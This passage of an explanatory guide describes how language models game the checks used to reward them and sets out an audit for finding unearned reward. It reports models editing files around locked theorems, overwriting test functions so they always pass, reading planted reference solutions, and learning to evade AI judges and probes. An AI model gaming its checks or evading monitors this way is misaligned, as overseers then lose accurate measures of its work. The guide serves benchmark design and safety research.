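Other mistakes make a problem too easy. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. No one had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) started a discussion that day, in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm that the formal statement was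 right.

The accompanying code may also prove only part of a result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, it reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries.

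A model can also learn to exploit the software around the kernel. During training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of accepted proofs jumped around step 80. The checker confirmed that the target theorem was unchanged but let the model edit the definitions and other text around it. A stricter checker that analyzed the structure of the whole file largely stopped the cheating. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) locks the theorem, allows only approved axioms and has a separate agent write each statement in advance, so the model can't choose an easier one to prove.

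### Why most tasks can't use formal proof

A formal proof needs a precise statement to prove, and most tasks don't have one. A good answer to a medical question has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and no set of axioms determines which treatment suits a patient.

Software is more suitable because a developer can prove that a program meets a written specification. But if a model also writes the specification, it can make the proof easy by requiring almost nothing of the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking.

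Even a question with a short answer may depend on facts that logic alone can't establish. In the thallium problem, a program could prove which salts on a list are 81% thallium by mass, but chemists would have to judge whether the list includes every salt that exists.

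## How can designers find out where a policy's reward comes from?

A policy's total reward doesn't show how much of it came from solving the task, so a designer has to take measurements that the training itself doesn't need. The audit described here has six steps. The first two come before training, the next three during it, and the last after the audit finds unearned reward.

### Step 1: Score policies that do no work

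The designer should first run the scorer on policies that can't have solved the task: one that returns nothing, one that always gives the same answer, one that chooses at random, and one that answers without seeing the question. On a sound four-option exam, the policy that returns nothing scores 0% and the others score about 25%.

When a policy scores above chance without seeing the question, the score usually points to a particular fault in the task. If a constant answer scores 40%, the answer key is unbalanced. If a model scores well with the question hidden, as one did on MMLU-Pro, the options reveal the answer.

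The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025), covers several of these faults. Designers can use one item to check whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, and two others to check whether it could pass by guessing. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty scoring in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten.

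In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The scorer counts these as passed if the database stays the same, so an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o did worse on the airline tasks, passing 35%.

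The scorer also checked for required text anywhere in the agent's reply, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass another 2% of the airline tasks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the retail tasks and found that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of 115, or about 4%. Impossible requests are still worth including because a good agent has to recognize them, but the scorer should also require the agent to tell the customer why it can't help.

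A wider set of fake submissions can expose more faults. Zhang and colleagues tested their benchmark with empty, invented and duplicated records. In the benchmark, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and cleans them. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones, and an empty file scored 0.648. The scorer had checked only the format and the agent's own report, not the records.

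A simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100 on this benchmark, while Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5. The software around the models handled most of the task, including retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates. When the models had to do this themselves and the scorer checked the records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

AI judges need the same test. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted ten responses with no content to a range of judges. On one set of questions, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 28.9% of the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it 0.5% of the time. A model trained to verify answers accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of problems from the MATH benchmark. Judges differ so much that a designer has to test the one that will supply the reward.

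### Step 2: Attack the scorer before the policy does

No-effort baselines catch only the crudest faults, so the designer can also have a capable model look for wrong solutions that pass. Wang and colleagues repeatedly attacked and repaired four agent benchmarks, which cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

The number of tasks found to be exploitable depends on the model used to attack them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had two Claude models try to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. An attempt counted as a success if the patch passed and behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. A stronger policy later in training may therefore exploit a task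 that an earlier attacking model could not.

Attackers can also solve the task by accident. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" matched that fix. An auditor who didn't compare the exploits with the fix would have reported sound tests as broken.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives practical rules for AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite part of a program and an automatic scorer selects the best versions:

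- Run the program twice on the same input and check that the output is identical, which catches programs that score well by chance.
- Distrust a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.
- Check that the model changed only the part of the program it was allowed to change.
- Test the winners on data the scorer didn't use.

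These checks detect different faults. A program with stored answers gives the same output twice, so only timing it or running it on new data would expose it. A fast result doesn't prove cheating, since some small problems take only microseconds to solve, but testing a larger input can show whether the program is computing its answers.

The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's "random" choices, to make scores repeatable. But a policy can exploit a seed that never changes. Rajan found a patch in an agent's training data that recognized the tests' seeds and returned answers from a table. Using new seeds for the final test would catch this.

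### Step 3: Compare the reward with a stricter verifier

During training, a second, stricter verifier can score some of the same rollouts without affecting the reward. It can be slower and more expensive to run than the training verifier because it scores only a sample. If reward rises while the stricter verifier's scores stay flat, the policy is probably learning to satisfy only the training verifier.

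EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test of this kind with about 750 programming problems. The researchers built 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and one secure verifier, then trained Qwen 3 models with the exploitable ones. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, so most of the improvement was genuine.

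Many of the gaps came from a genuine attempt with a bug that the weaker tests missed, not from a deliberate exploit. Such reward is still unearned, but better tests would remove it, whereas stopping an exploit may require protecting the scorer.

A small gap with one model is also weak evidence of a small gap with another. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI trained models on examples of exploits and then tested them on new kinds. When not asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%, although both could find about 35% when asked.

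The designer should count disagreements in both directions. If the training verifier wrongly accepts 10% of rollouts and wrongly rejects another 10%, the two average scores are equal, and only comparing individual rollouts would show that a tenth of them earned reward they shouldn't have.

For programming tasks, a reference solution can serve as the stricter verifier. Rajan ran 873 rewarded patches from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open programming agent, leaving out copies of the reference fix. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the fix on cases described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong (6.9% of all 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear, so treating every difference as an error would have nearly tripled the estimate. Two other AI reviews gave broadly similar results, but no person checked the labels.

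A second AI judge is a weaker choice, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model while an AI judge penalized apparent cheating. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model learned to evade it. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses.

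### Step 4: Read rollouts and track simple counts

If rewards add up over many steps, the best rollouts to examine first are those with the highest totals. Rollouts in which the policy repeats a rewarded action will usually be near the top, as with the padded solution that earned about 146 when a correct answer was worth 5.

If the reward is only 0 or 1, all successes have the same reward, so the designer can't use reward to choose which ones to read. The designer can instead read successes on problems the policy rarely solves, since these are the most likely to be lucky, and on problems where its success rate suddenly jumped.

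Zhu and colleagues found a fault this way in CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In trial runs, agents passed the tasks for one type of attack suspiciously often. They were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could reach that server directly. Blocking direct access lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points.

Designers also need a random sample of rollouts, because rollouts chosen for being unusual can't show how common a shortcut is. If they find no shortcuts in 50 random rollouts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%.

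Three simple counts can cover every rollout:

- **Length.** In the training run that led Zhao and colleagues to test contentless responses, the average response fell below 30 tokens while the judge kept accepting them.
- **Repetition.** The designer should count repeated phrases and tool calls separately for accepted and rejected rollouts, since a loop becomes more dangerous once it earns reward.
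- **Answer frequencies.** If 12% of the correct answers are 2 but the policy answers 2 on 30% of problems, it is probably using 2 as a default guess.

All three counts work as warning signs only if the designer keeps them out of the reward.

### Step 5: Plant shortcuts and log their use

A designer can also put a known shortcut in the environment and record whether the policy takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) developed this method with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni used it in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which adds a folder named "admin" to each of 89 command-line tasks. The folder contains the reference solution and the tests, and software logs every attempt to open them.

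The table shows how often five models opened the files under three of the five prompts. The vague warning told the models to avoid any vulnerability that would let them solve the task in an unintended way. The explicit ban told them not to read the folder.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
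| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Designers can reliably tell from the log that an agent opened a file, but not why it did so or whether it needed the contents. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, so some agents that got no warning may have been exploring normally. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The figures for agents that got the vague warning are better evidence of misbehavior, because those agents had been told to avoid unintended solutions.

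A low rate means that the policy seldom took that shortcut under those conditions, but it may still take others. In the games that Roth and colleagues built, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in 8% of its runs but read its opponent's secret instructions in 34%. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found that GLM-5.2 took the planted shortcut more often than three other models, yet cheated least of the four on a benchmark with impossible tests.

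Planted files don't measure lucky guesses, and a capable agent may recognize them as a trap. The designer should also keep planted shortcuts out of the rewarded training tasks, or at least give no reward for using them, because rewarding their use could train the agent to do what the audit is meant to detect.

### Step 6: Penalize, discard or repair

Once the audit has found a shortcut, the designer can penalize rollouts that use it, discard them from training, or repair the task. Penalizing and discarding both depend on a detector, and even a few cases it misses can matter a lot.

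Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts use a hack that earns a reward of 1, the other 8 fail honestly and earn 0, and the detector catches 7 of the 8 hacks. The table shows the advantages GRPO would calculate, counting a discarded rollout as 0 in the average.

| What happens to a caught hack | Missed hack | Caught hack | Honest failure | Average over all 8 hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | +2.83 | – | −0.35 | +0.35 |
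| Reward reduced to 0 | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Reward reduced to −1 | +2.29 | −1.04 | +0.63 | −0.63 |

Hacking still becomes more common if designers discard the hacks they catch or only cancel their reward. It becomes less common only if a penalty gives caught hacks less reward than honest failures. But a larger penalty also strengthens the incentive to deceive the detector, and it does more harm when the detector flags honest work.

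Wong and colleagues studied this trade-off by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3, but the model could replace the test function with one that always passed. Without a detector, the model learned to make this replacement in all ten runs. They tried two detectors: an AI judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With an ordinary penalty from either one, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

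Penalties worth half the reward for passing didn't stop the hacking. Larger penalties suppressed it better but encouraged the model to evade the detector. When the maximum penalty was twice the reward and grew with the detector's score, 40% of runs broke down, and almost all of the model's answers in them were wrong.

Discarding rollouts flagged by the probe stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to avoid detection, though hacks that the probe had never recognized still got through. When the AI judge flagged the rollouts, discarding them worked no better than penalizing them.

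A detector's accuracy before training did not reliably predict its usefulness. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes and were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Real detectors make predictable mistakes, which do more harm than random ones, as they do in verifiers. For example, the AI judge was more likely to miss a hack that came with an explanation, and the share of hacks with explanations rose from 5% to 29% when the model trained against the judge.

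A random 90% detector can work because it can make hacks earn less on average than honest attempts. A hack earns 3.5 if the detector misses it and 0.5 after a penalty of 3, so it averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. If 35% of honest attempts pass and the detector wrongly penalizes a tenth of all honest attempts, honest attempts average 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. They earn more than hacks only if the model can already solve enough of the problems.

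Easier problems therefore reduce hacking. With no detector, the model hacked in all ten runs when it could initially solve 20% of the problems, but in only six when it could solve 49%. Combining easier problems with a more sensitive detector and a stronger judge also reduced two other kinds of hacking, agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses and inventing facts in biographies. Wong and colleagues still conclude that monitoring can't replace designing the environment carefully.

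Repairing the task removes the reward for the shortcut, so the policy would earn no reward by evading a detector. But a bad repair can make the task impossible. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model failed on the correct fix. An AI judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was.

Rajan therefore kept a new test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the open agent's training data. Repair is best when a reference solution makes this check possible. Discarding tasks works well when only a few of them have the fault. A penalty is safest when a program can identify the shortcut exactly.

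### A worked audit

Suppose an agent has to investigate a shop's sales ledgers. Each ledger has 200 rows, and one of four clerks has falsified three of them. The agent earns 0.2 whenever it flags a false row and 1 for naming the right clerk, so a complete solution earns 1.6.

A no-effort baseline that always names the same clerk earns 0.4 on average, because that clerk is guilty in 40% of the ledgers. One that flags every row earns 0.6, because wrong flags aren't penalized. A policy that does both averages 1.0 without reading the ledgers.

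After training, the agent earns 1,400 points over 1,000 rollouts. It earns 700 of these by naming the right clerk and the other 700 from 3,500 rewarded flags.

The designer starts with the flags in the log. Of these, 1,500 were for rows the agent had already flagged, so 300 points came from repetition. Another 300 flags came from rollouts that flagged every row, so 60 points came from guessing. For 1,600 flags, the agent had read the row and found the error, so 320 points came from real work. The other 100 flags were for rows the agent had never opened, and their 20 points remain unexplained.

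It is harder to tell how the agent got the clerks' names right. In 425 rollouts, the agent never opened the rows that identify the culprit. It still named the right clerk in 170 of them, or 40%, which is exactly how often it would be right by always giving the same name, so the designer counts these as guesses. In the other 575 rollouts, it was right 530 times. The designer reruns those 530 on copies of the ledgers in which a different clerk is guilty. The agent is right again in 480 cases, which the designer counts as solved, and wrong in 50, which remain unexplained.

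| Source of reward | Naming the clerk | Flagging rows | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 480 | 320 | 800 | 57% |
| Guessed | 170 | 60 | 230 | 16% |
| Repeated | 0 | 300 | 300 | 21% |
| Unexplained | 50 | 20 | 70 | 5% |
| Total | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 100% |

The solved figure is slightly uncertain. A random guesser would pass the rerun a quarter of the time, so if all 50 failures were guesses, about 17 of the 480 successes would be guesses too. Some of the 50 may instead be real solutions followed by an ordinary mistake.

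The designer can now fix the largest faults. Rewarding each false row only once removes the gain from repetition. Subtracting 0.01 for each wrong flag reduces the score for flagging every row from 0.6 to −1.37. Making each clerk guilty equally often lowers the average reward for always naming the same clerk from 0.4 to 0.25, and asking for the stolen amount as well would lower it much further.

The next step is to read the unexplained rollouts. The designer might find that the program that falsified the rows left an extra space in each one, and that the agent searched for that space. That would explain the 100 flags on unopened rows and reveal a shortcut that none of the baselines tested. If the 50 unexplained names still have no clear cause, they should stay in their own row of the table, because dividing them among the other rows would assume that they resemble the cases the designer already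 understands.
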